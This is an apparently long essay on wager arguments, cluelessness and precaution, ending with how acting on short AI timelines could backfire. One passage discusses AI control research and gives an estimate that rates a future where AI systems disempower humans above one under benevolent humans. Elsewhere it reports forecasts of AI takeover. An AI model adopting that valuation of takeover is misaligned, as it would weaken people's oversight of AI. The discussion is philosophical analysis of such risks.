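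A counter-wager doesn't depend on a sharp boundary between the two kinds, because smaller imbalances can change the decision as the stakes grow. An approximate symmetry that is good enough for deciding whether to cross a road may therefore be too rough for assessing a wager.

One proposal is to drop the two categories and consider how easily a probability would change. A probability is resilient if more thought or evidence would hardly change it, and fragile if they could change it a lot. Someone who thinks that helping the woman is as likely to prevent a dictator as to produce one would think the same after a year of study, because no research could trace the causal chain. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that population growth is good on balance might move to 30% or 70% after a month of reading. On this view, people in complex cases do have probabilities, but they haven't yet thought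 about them enough.

### Acting when the sign is unclear

The simplest policy is to pick a best guess for p and use it to maximize expected value. Greaves calls this the sceptical response because it denies that complex cluelessness is special, and she allows that it may be correct. In the bednet example, an agent whose best guess is 50% should donate. An agent with the same evidence but a best guess of 35% should not, because the expected value of donating would then be −0.5. The policy always gives an answer, but that answer can depend on little more than the agent's temperament.

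*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) quotes a writer named Lewis, who defends best guesses by arguing that people's guesses about hard geopolitical questions are better than chance, so their guesses about long-term consequences should at least be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence of this, and that our intuitions about the distant future may systematically track something other than the truth. The reply has some force, because forecasters eventually learn who won an election, but nobody has learned how a charitable donation affected the next thousand years.

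Mogensen thinks a single number would be more precise than the evidence supports. He considers agents with imprecise credences, which philosophers represent as a set of probability functions that the evidence doesn't rule out. If p ranges from 30% to 60%, the donation's expected value ranges from −1 to 2, so the agent needs a new rule for choosing. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, under which an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every function in the set. Donating has the higher expected value under some functions and keeping the money does under others, so the agent may do either.

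Mogensen applies this rule to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. He cites an estimate that the malaria charity can save a young child's life for less than $4,500. But its work could also slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction through its effects on population, the environment and technology. So many future lives are at stake that changing this risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh the direct benefits. Mogensen therefore thinks that at least one reasonable probability function will favor Make-A-Wish. If so, an agent who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the malaria charity.

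This does not make the two charities equally good. If they were, a small discount on bednets would make them the better choice. But because the range of expected values is wide, some probability functions would still favor Make-A-Wish after the discount. Mogensen suspects that the same problem affects work on preventing extinction, for which there is little evidence of success. He is still inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but does not know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty.

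The maximality rule also has strange results. Mogensen describes a pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga. One pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other has the opposite payoffs. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but if the agent's probability for the claim ranges from 20% to 80%, the rule permits them to decline both bets, one after the other. Mogensen also considers a rule that ranks acts by their lowest expected value, but he finds it too pessimistic to be rationally required.

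A greater difficulty for counter-wagers that use imprecise credences is that a single credence function can block a recommendation. If 99 functions favor an act and one opposes it, the rule treats the act as optional, so the result depends on exactly which functions belong in the set. Mogensen concedes that he cannot prove that a rational agent's set must be wide enough to support his conclusion, and he appeals to intuition instead.

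Suppose the agent can first commission a study that would reveal for certain whether the indirect effects of donating are good or bad. The agent would then donate only if they were good, gaining 6 units with probability p and otherwise nothing. The table gives the expected value of each policy, before subtracting the cost of the study.

| Chance that the indirect effects are good | Never donate | Donate now | Study first |
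|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −1 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |

An agent whose best guess is 50% should pay up to 2 units for the study. An agent whose probabilities range from 30% to 60% should buy it if it costs less than 1.6 units, because buying it is then the best policy at every probability in the range. The agent can therefore have a clear reason to investigate even when the maximality rule permits both donating and refusing. However, real studies are seldom this decisive, waiting may do harm, and in simple cluelessness there is nothing useful to study.

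### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Research is also limited when nobody knows which questions to ask. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that we are unaware of many of the possibilities that matter most. The possibilities we can name, such as a takeover by AI systems with bad aims, are too vague to value precisely. We can complete any list of hypotheses by adding "something else", but we then have to estimate how each act would turn out if none of the listed hypotheses were true.

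DiGiovanni thinks that once we discover a new possibility, we can no longer assume this catch-all hypothesis affects every act equally just because we don't know which acts it favors. Learning of an unexpected way for an act to backfire should change our view of how many similar dangers remain, though it is unclear by how much. We also don't discover possibilities at random. People who like to take action may notice more reasons to act, while people who dislike risk may notice more reasons not to.

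A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2026 summary objected that information about our biases should make us less clueless, because we can correct for them. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests corrections in several directions and that it is unclear how to combine them. This is complex cluelessness about possibilities not yet described. The argument is most convincing in fields where new considerations have already reversed earlier conclusions. Where that has never happened, an agent could still treat the unknown possibilities as neutral until it discovers a reason not to.

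DiGiovanni's 2025 essay gives a numerical example about research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals. In the version below, the research makes an AI takeover less likely and every other outcome more likely. The last two columns give alternative estimates of each outcome's value.

| Future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, estimate A | Value, estimate B |
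|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems disempower humans | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The research is good on estimate A and bad on estimate B, which differ only in the value they assign to a future under benevolent humans. DiGiovanni admits to inventing the numbers, and argues that nothing justifies narrower ranges. But on estimate B, a future under AI systems that seized power is more than three times as valuable as one under benevolent humans. DiGiovanni suggests that humans might turn out to be less cooperative than AI systems, or might reflect less before fixing their values permanently. That is possible, but many people would give estimate B much less weight than estimate A, and they cannot use that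 judgment under the maximality rule once both estimates are in the set. DiGiovanni also quotes Greaves and William MacAskill, who deny that any reasonable set includes a function on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100.

The 2026 summary concludes that, if we consider everyone's welfare impartially, we have no justification for preferring any act to any other. Values such as honesty and compassion can still guide us. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* collected objections to the argument in August 2026. One way to resist the argument is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and choose based on the rest. DiGiovanni says this would arguably favor causes with near-term benefits.

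If unawareness of some possibilities prevents a defender of a wager from showing that an act does more good than harm, it also prevents a critic from showing the opposite. To recommend against the act, the critic needs evidence that favors the mirror hypothesis.

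## What kind of evidence breaks the symmetry

Evidence can support a wager by making the high-stakes hypothesis more probable, or by making it more probable that the recommended act would help if the hypothesis were true. Seeing flames in a smoky kitchen proves that there is a fire, but it doesn't show whether throwing water on it would help, because water puts out burning paper but spreads burning oil.

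Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to their head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns that it could be loaded. Nothing suggests that it is, but the visitor should still heed the warning. If the pistol is loaded, there is no doubt about what pulling the trigger would do, and nobody has a comparable story in which pulling it saves a life.

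Let h be the probability of the hypothesis, and s the probability that the act helps if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the act costs c, gains V if it helps and loses V if it backfires. The chance of the gain is h × s and the chance of the loss is h × (1 − s), so the net value of the act is

h × (2s − 1) × V − c.

The table gives this value when V is 1,000 and c is 5.

| Probability of the hypothesis | Act helps with probability 40% | 50% | 60% |
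|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −7 | −5 | −3 |
| 10% | −25 | −5 | 15 |
| 90% | −185 | −5 | 175 |

Stronger evidence for the hypothesis magnifies the effect of s without changing its direction. When s is 50%, the act is worth −5 even if the hypothesis is almost certain, and when s is 40%, stronger evidence makes the act much worse. A defender of the wager still needs some evidence for the hypothesis, because the expected gain has to cover the cost. With these numbers, s has to be above 75% if the hypothesis has a probability of 1%, but only above 52.5% if it has a probability of 10%.

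### Where an asymmetry can come from

A known causal mechanism is usually the best evidence of whether an act helps or harms, but it can mislead when other mechanisms push the opposite way. Hansson's example is a flying robot the size of an insect, which nanotechnology might make possible. Armies could use such robots to attack, which is a reason not to develop them. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. A critic can add that terrorists would have the robots too, and a supporter can reply that the robots would make terrorists easier to find. Each mechanism is believable, and Hansson leaves the dispute open.

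A track record of similar acts can show that something works even if nobody knows why. But people may have misjudged which of those acts succeeded. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that people long believed forest fires always harmed the environment, and that ecologists now disagree. While that belief lasted, putting out any fire would have counted as a success. Wagers also tend to concern events without close precedents, so it may be unclear which past acts are similar enough to count.

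Testimony is useful if the speaker has reason to know the truth and would have said something else if the facts were different. The mugger's promise is weak evidence because a swindler would make it too. Political arguments can have the same problem when they come from interested parties. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, observes that European farmers appeal to caution about genetically modified crops partly to hold back American competitors, who are more likely to grow them. Even an honest expert may know that a hypothesis is true without knowing what acting on it would lead to. A toxicologist may be sure that a chemical causes cancer but have no idea what manufacturers would replace it with.

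Structural facts concern the makeup of a whole population, and they can favor one side even if we know nothing about the individual case. A traveler who asks a stranger for directions relies on helpful strangers outnumbering malicious ones. This inference fails if the traveler's experience comes from an unrepresentative sample, such as a quiet village, and the stranger is waiting outside a station where thieves look for tourists.

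### Uneven search

People who favor an act look harder for hypotheses under which it helps. Suppose there are 20 equally important ways for an act to help and 20 for it to backfire, and its supporters find half of the first group and a tenth of the second. Their list has ten reasons for the act and two against, a five-to-one ratio that comes entirely from how they searched. Dividing each count by its rate of discovery would restore the balance, but in practice nobody knows the rates.

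Hansson describes two related mistakes in debates about new technologies. People consider only the possibilities that somebody has already raised, and they select the ones that suit their existing views. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology say it could cure major diseases, and opponents say that self-replicating machines could replace humanity. Hansson finds that each group notices the uncertainty in the other's predictions and plays down the uncertainty in its own.

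Sunstein traces similar errors in public policy to ordinary habits of thought. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might take away and overlook what it might provide. They worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, and to neglect a regulation's wider effects when they focus on a single problem. Critics of a wager can search unevenly too, since anyone who would rather not pay the mugger has a motive to think of beings who punish payment.

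Hansson proposes two tests that force people to look for counterarguments. The first is whether the same act could just as plausibly have an opposite effect of at least equal importance. For example, brain implants might allow someone to control other people's behavior, but they might also restore movement to people with disabilities. The second is whether the effect is just as plausible without the act. Hansson thinks the fear of a "nano divide" between rich and poor probably fails this test, because any useful new technology could create such a gap. The hope that nanotechnology will provide cheap desalination also fails unless someone can outline how nanotechnology would do it, since the solution might come from biotechnology instead.

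The tests help people find possibilities they have left out, but are less helpful for weighing them. Hansson allows an opposite effect to defeat an argument if nobody can tell which effect is more plausible. But being unable to rank two possibilities is different from having reason to think them equal, as the discussion of complex cluelessness showed. Hansson does add that an equally important opposite effect only invalidates the original argument and is no reason to do the reverse.

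### The precautionary principle

Precautionary principles bring wager-like reasoning into law and public policy. The best-known version came from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Sunstein reports that at least fourteen international documents contain a variation on the idea.

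Turner and Hartzell build on a 2002 paper in which Neil Manson divides every version of the precautionary principle into three parts: a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge about whether the activity would cause it, and a remedy. Manson's "catastrophe principle" combines the worst damage with the weakest standard of knowledge, so the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies the remedy. This is close to Pascal's wager, with belief as the precaution and eternal suffering as the catastrophe. Manson raises the counterpart of the many-gods objection, that the precaution itself might lead to a catastrophe.

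Sunstein's counter-wager relies on more ordinary dangers. He argues that a strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating, doing nothing and anything in between create some risk. A ban on a genetically modified crop might protect butterflies, for instance, but Turner and Hartzell mention the argument that such crops could reduce hunger. Sunstein says the principle seems to give advice only because people look at some of the risks and not others.

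The usual reply is that far-fetched threats don't count. According to Hopster, scholars who otherwise disagree about the precautionary principle seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against realistic possibilities. Such a threshold answers Manson because it removes invented catastrophes from both sides, but it doesn't fully answer Sunstein. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the contradiction returns whenever the harms of the precaution meet the same threshold.

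Suppose strong evidence shows that a pesticide poisons drinking water, and regulators consider banning it. A ban might also cause serious crop failures. The table shows what the principle recommends, depending on the threshold and on the evidence about crop failures.

| Evidence a threat needs in order to count | Crop failures merely possible | Some evidence of crop failures | Strong evidence of crop failures |
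|---|---|---|---|
| Mere possibility | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Some evidence | Ban | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Strong evidence | Ban | Ban | Contradiction |

Steel therefore adds a consistency requirement. A version of the principle can justify a precaution only if the same version does not also count against it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Steel has regulators first choose a level of safety and then use the weakest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. That standard is some evidence in the first column of the table and strong evidence in the second. No standard works in the third, so the regulators would have to look for a milder measure, such as restricting the pesticide near wells. If several measures pass, Steel's principle of efficiency favors the cheapest.

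Steel's rule can break a tie that a fixed threshold can't because it compares the evidence on the two sides. It works only if the evidence is unequal, and even then it leaves out the size of the harms, which an expected value calculation needs. In the middle column, crop failures might kill a hundred times as many people as the pesticide, so the ban could be a mistake even though the evidence for crop failures is weaker.

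Steel rejects letting the context decide which dangers count, though that would be an easier way to avoid contradiction. Per Sandin had suggested that giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and that the growth of resistant bacteria is outside that context. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious effect of the treatment. Sandin's suggestion would in effect make it a rule to look harder for some dangers than for others.

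Turner and Hartzell warn that requiring a great deal of evidence before a threat counts would stop the precautionary principle from applying to the uncertain cases it was meant for. They also ask how anyone could identify the most effective precaution without understanding the causes involved. Even when a threat is well supported, it can therefore be unclear whether a remedy would help or do harm.

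Defenders of the principle answer Sunstein that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a collection of historical case studies in support, and Sunstein himself cites a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly to dangers such as asbestos and sulfur dioxide. These cases show that the two risks can be very unequal. But cases of harmful delay cannot show how often hasty regulation has done harm, so they are weak evidence that the next precaution will help.

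### The evidentialist's wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, applies a wager to decision theory itself. In its example, an agent can take either box B alone or both boxes A and B. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only box B, and is empty if it foresaw that the agent would take both.

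Causal decision theory recommends the act that is likely to cause the best outcome. It recommends taking both boxes, because the contents of box B are already fixed and taking both saves one more life. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that provides the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is 99% reliable, taking only box B saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both saves (0.01 × 11) + (0.99 × 1) = 1.1. The difference is 8.8 lives, so the choice matters 8.8 times as much on the evidential theory as on the causal one, where the difference is one life.

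An agent with only 1% credence in the evidential theory should still take both boxes on these figures, because 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 is less than 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. But other people may reason similarly and face similar choices. The agent's choice is then evidence about theirs, which raises the stakes on the evidential theory but not on the causal theory. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 such people are enough to reverse the advice, even if the agent's choice to take one box raises the chance that each of them does the same by only one percentage point. They cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

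According to the wager, an altruistic agent should usually follow evidential decision theory even if the agent thinks it is probably false. This assumes that an agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct should weigh the theories by how much is at stake under each, a view that MacAskill and colleagues defend but regard as an open question.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" presents a counter-wager to its own argument. An agent can take one or both of two boxes, the first containing $10,000 for charity and the second possibly containing $20,000. An evil twin, who always makes the same choice, faces a version with half the money and gives it to an "anti-charity" that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Without the twin, the evidential theory favors taking only the second box by $9,600. The twin reduces this to $4,800, less than the $10,000 at stake on the causal theory. By the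 same arithmetic, two such twins would reduce it to zero, and a third would make the evidential theory favor taking both boxes. People who share the agent's aims but tend to make the opposite choice would have the same effect.

MacAskill and colleagues first reply that an agent with no reason to feel special should expect more people to choose as they do than to choose the opposite. They also argue that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If more people chose the opposite, the stakes on the evidential theory would still be enormous, but it would recommend taking both boxes.

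The argument from coincidence shows that the imbalance is probably large, but not which way it goes. Suppose the agent knows that one group, allies or opponents, outnumbers the other by a million, and considers each equally likely to be the larger. The expected surplus of allies is then zero, so the agent's choice is no stronger evidence of good outcomes elsewhere than of bad ones. The same is true of Greaves's random walks, where the effects almost certainly don't cancel but their expected sum is zero.

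A small difference in confidence is enough to change this. If the agent is 51% confident that allies are the larger group, the expected surplus is (0.51 × 1,000,000) − (0.49 × 1,000,000) = 20,000, well above the 1,025 needed. An agent who wants to cure a fatal disease has good reason to be at least that confident. An evil-twin opponent would have to want patients to die, and very few people do. The agent also knows of one person who has the agent's aims and decides this way, namely the agent, and knows of no one who decides this way with the opposite aims.

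The structural evidence therefore breaks the tie for aims that nearly everyone shares, at least if the other decision-makers are human. It is much weaker for an agent who wants to help one side of an evenly divided political dispute, because many people who reason the same way will support the other side. MacAskill and colleagues also count aliens among the possible similar agents, and we have no data on what aliens aim for.

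The wager is harder to assess in an infinite universe, which might contain infinitely many allies and infinitely many opponents. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the expected value of each act within larger and larger regions around the agent. The wager then works if allies are the majority in every region above a certain size. But they acknowledge that moving people to different places could reverse the recommendation, even if no one's welfare changed.

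### The normative realist's wager

Non-naturalist normative realism is the view that there are facts about what matters or what we should do that don't depend on anyone's mind or reduce to facts about the natural world. Some people who find this view improbable still act as if it were true, because they think nothing would matter otherwise. On their reasoning, every other possibility has zero leverage, like the moral theories that Ross excludes because they rank no act above another.

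In *Against the normative realist's wager*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies with a thought experiment in which an angel named Martha, who knows whether realism is true, offers an agent a deal. She will give the agent $100 if realism is true, but will burn the agent, the agent's family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. Suppose the agent has 1% credence in realism and 99% in nihilism, the view that there are no normative facts. The wager counts the burning as zero loss, so the expected gain is 0.01 × $100 = $1. By its reasoning the agent should accept the deal, but Carlsmith would refuse it.

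Martha's offer works as a counter-wager because accepting it does terrible harm if realism is false. The realist can dismiss this harm only by showing that it wouldn't matter. Evidence that realism is true can't show this, because it bears on how likely realism is, not on how much the burning would matter if realism is false.

Carlsmith's first reason for thinking that it would count is that things might matter even if the natural world is all there is. To test how much credence an agent gives this third view, besides realism and nihilism, he offers two buttons. The red button saves one life if realism is true, and the blue one saves N lives if it is false. An agent with 10% credence in realism, 1% in the third view and 89% in nihilism should be indifferent when N is 10, because 0.10 × 1 = 0.01 × 10. If N is 9, this agent should press the red button, giving up a 90% chance of saving nine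 lives for a 10% chance of saving one. Carlsmith would press the blue button even if N were one half, and he suspects that many people who endorse the wager would not accept the bets it implies.

His other reason applies even if nihilism is the only alternative. If nihilism is true, there are no facts about what we should care about, so nothing requires us to be indifferent to burning children. People who believed nihilism could still care and make decisions. A realist may object that such caring would have no justification, and that a decision is about what one should do. Carlsmith answers that this objection already assumes that only worlds with a "should" matter to the decision.

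Neither side can settle that last point neutrally. Still, the bets are good evidence about what a person values, and if someone would refuse Martha's deal, they count against treating the harm as zero for that person. They don't refute someone who sincerely wouldn't care about anything if realism were false. Carlsmith grants that such a person does better to accept the wager than to become completely indifferent.

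Some realists might instead claim that things matter less without objective values, rather than not at all. If everything matters ten times as much when realism is true, the agent with the two buttons becomes indifferent only when N is 100. But Carlsmith suggests that the commands of a God who created all of reality might matter more than the realist's impersonal facts, and then imagines a monster whose commands matter vastly more again. The realist can't rank these possibilities by how much each would matter if it were true, because the monster's commands are stipulated to matter most.

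Realism also leaves open what the objective values are. Carlsmith doubts realism mainly because he thinks it would leave us without the right kind of access to the facts it describes. If so, someone who acts only on the worlds where realism is true has little evidence about which acts are good there. A realist can answer that moral intuition provides some access and clearly favors relieving suffering. But Carlsmith expects such basic goals to look good on most views, with or without the wager. He thinks the wager is more likely to change a decision when a person's moral views depend on whether realism is true. His example is someone who would value creating new happy lives if realism were true and be indifferent otherwise, but intuitions about creating new lives conflict.

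## How acting on short AI timelines can backfire if timelines are long

Many serious forecasters believe that transformative AI is a decade or more away, so a critic of the wager on short AI timelines can use that as the rival hypothesis instead of inventing a god. But a late arrival counts as a mirror hypothesis only if having prepared for an early one would then do damage. The evidence of such damage is stronger for some kinds of preparation than for others.

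### Backfire and opportunity cost

The research team in the opening example gave AI a 20% chance of coming soon. Its work aimed at an early arrival gained 10 units if AI came soon and nothing if it came late. Work aimed at a late arrival would have gained 2 units in the late case, so a team that chooses the early-arrival work forgoes those 2 units if AI comes late. The team's table already includes this opportunity cost, in the row for work aimed at a late arrival.

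Work backfires if it leaves the late world worse off than doing nothing would have, which makes the late-world entry in the table negative. At the team's odds, the work is worse on average than doing nothing if the damage exceeds 2.5 units, because 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.2 × 10.

Most of the long projects that Toby Ord defends in his essay for Forethought are opportunity costs of acting on short timelines. He lists founding a research field, writing a book, finishing a PhD and training students, all of which take years to produce results. When he began *The Precipice*, his book on the largest risks to humanity, he worried that AI might arrive too soon for it to matter, but he is now glad he wrote it. A book takes about five years to have its effect, and Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by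 only a fifth. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stay with it about half the time.

The losses from abandoning such projects can be very large. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. But failing to found an organization like this only forgoes a benefit and doesn't make the world worse than it was. The forgone benefit is a reason to prefer work that assumes AI will arrive late, but it isn't evidence that work that assumes an early arrival does harm.

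### Forecasts in late 2026

Any damage from acting on short timelines counts for more if long timelines are likely, and forecasters disagree widely about how likely they are. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small group. Six days later, in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board.

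| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Ord | AI that could take over if its aims were bad, and that doubles the rate of progress | Median of 2038 |
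| Lifland and colleagues | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, far better than humans at almost everything | About one in three within a year, if developers don't slow down |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The survey's milestone is a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Experts were asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. But the experts still expect noticeable change before 2050, and they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least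 as much as agriculture did.

Some surprising news also came out while the survey was still open. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete, based on how many hours they would take a skilled human. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. On May 8, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

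METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and Lifland and colleagues name that report as the biggest single reason for their new forecasts. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat higher confidence. Even under the group's most aggressive model at the time, there was less than a 4% chance of the AI-driven acceleration that it inferred from METR's figures in November. Earlier in the year, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's members, had given a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

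Christiano began his talk at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). If it happened, he said, a person who tried to stop the AI systems would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%. He put the three-year risk near 50%, assuming that AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

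These forecasts greatly affect how much weight a harm in the late case should get. At the research team's odds, a unit of harm in the late case counts four times as much as a unit of gain in the early case. At even odds, which lie in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for an arrival before 2028, the two count equally. The survey's figures reach the team's 20% only by 2039, so they imply a much lower probability of arrival within the next few years. The November forecasts deserve more weight than the spring survey because they use newer evidence. But a group that changed its mind this much in three months could change it again, so it would be rash to treat the late case as negligible.

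### Costly policies

In March 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sorted policies in issue 405 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, by whether we would regret them if short timelines proved wrong. His "no regret" actions help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. They include building up independent testing of AI systems, helping governments monitor AI's effects on the economy, and investing in the security of AI companies. Clark thought these actions would almost certainly be too little if powerful systems came in late 2026 or 2027. He also gave three examples of stronger actions that people might regret.

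| Action | Gain if AI comes soon | Damage if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at leading AI companies | Less risk from hackers and disloyal staff | Slower progress, unhappy staff, and companies that later abandon the measures |
| Compulsory testing by outsiders before release | A chance to catch dangerous models in time | Friction in development, and political blowback |
| Dramatic warnings or demonstrations of misuse | Policymakers pay attention | A public that ignores later warnings |

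The direct harm from the first two is hard to dispute, and it grows with time. A security regime that does 1 unit of harm a year does 2 units if AI arrives in two years and 15 if it arrives in fifteen. If AI arrives late, the regime will have deprived people of the benefits of faster progress. A company or a government can limit this harm by relaxing the rules once the early years have passed, so the total depends on how quickly they admit that the bet on short timelines has failed.

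Blowback would be worse, because it could outlast the policy. If timelines are long and a company drops its extreme security measures for its old routines, the only loss is what the company gave up while the measures were in place. It ends up less secure than before only if the experience turns staff and managers against ordinary precautions too. Clark raises a retreat from extreme security as a possibility but gives no example. He says the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, felt like a preview of the blowback to compulsory testing. The debate is good evidence that such proposals meet strong opposition, but it doesn't show much about whether a testing law, once in force, would make later safety laws harder to pass.

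The warning in Clark's third example might give somebody the idea by vividly describing a misuse. That risk counts against the warning whether AI arrives early or late, so a critic who wants a harm specific to long timelines can point instead to the loss of public trust.

### Warnings that look false

People who believe that AI may arrive soon have a reason to warn others, since governments and companies will have more time to prepare if the warnings are right. But if AI comes late, the warnings may make people less willing to listen when the danger is near.

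Ord is especially worried about forecasts that name a single year. Forecasters may mean the year as a median, with an even chance that the event comes later, but he thinks most people take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027 because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. *AI 2027* presented the year as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Ord suggests that by 2035, people who work on catastrophic risks from AI could have lost much of their influence because the changes they talked about had not come.

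In 2023, when prominent scientists and company heads signed public statements about AI and extinction, some people in the field already feared that the campaign had succeeded too early. Politicians had staked their reputations on the issue and would look foolish if five years passed with only familiar harms, such as bias and misinformation. They might then ignore the next warning, even if it came just as the risk became acute.

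A common reply is that AI will be so impressive by then that nobody will think the early warnings silly. This reply has held up well so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's leap from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In November, they read METR's report as showing that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast that is off by a year or two is unlikely to discredit anyone for long if AI is visibly advancing.

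But impressive technology may not keep people worried. If AI systems are useful and cause no catastrophe for ten years, many people may conclude that the alarmists nearly deprived them of something good. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would become in the public mind, which hints at this gap between capability and concern. The survey it used showed no increase, although the forecasters had the impression that people were talking about AI much more.

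This problem is worse for wager arguments than for ordinary forecasts, because a person who warns about an improbable hypothesis will usually seem to have been wrong. If Christiano's 10% estimate for the coming year is exactly right, the year has a 90% chance of passing without a takeover. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, its author doubted that most people can make sense of a 10% risk of disaster. They tend to hear either that the disaster won't happen or that it will, and if they hear that it will, they feel misled when it doesn't.

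A successful warning can also look false. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, and when January 1, 2000 passed without major failures, many people decided there had never been a problem. If warnings about AI persuade companies to be careful and nothing terrible happens by 2030, observers could draw the same conclusion.

Whether lost credibility amounts to a backfire depends on what the public would have thought without any warnings. A discredited field in 2035 might still have more researchers, institutions and political contacts than one that had kept quiet, and the warnings do net harm only if distrust outweighs these gains. Nobody has shown that it would, and careful speakers can reduce the harm by giving a range of dates, as Ord does.

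### Export controls on chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) describes what these controls could achieve if superintelligence is only a few years away and requires the best chips, which only American companies can supply. Delaying China for those few years would then let American companies build superintelligence first, giving the United States a permanent economic and military advantage.

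If AI comes late, the export controls may no longer be holding China back by the time it matters. Ord points out that by 2035 the controls will have given China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to do it. The policy would then have defeated its own aim, leaving the United States with a smaller lead than if it had kept selling chips to China. Ord reports that the White House considered this risk when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

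Some of the 2026 evidence supports him. Chinese officials had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington research center CSIS, argues that the fear of losing foreign supplies finally changed buyers' behavior. Chinese chipmaking equipment had 10–15% of the home market before the controls tightened, and its share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025. In ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), the head of the American chip designer Nvidia says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The brokerage firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025 and predicted that it would fall to 8% in 2026, while the Chinese company Huawei's share would rise to about half.

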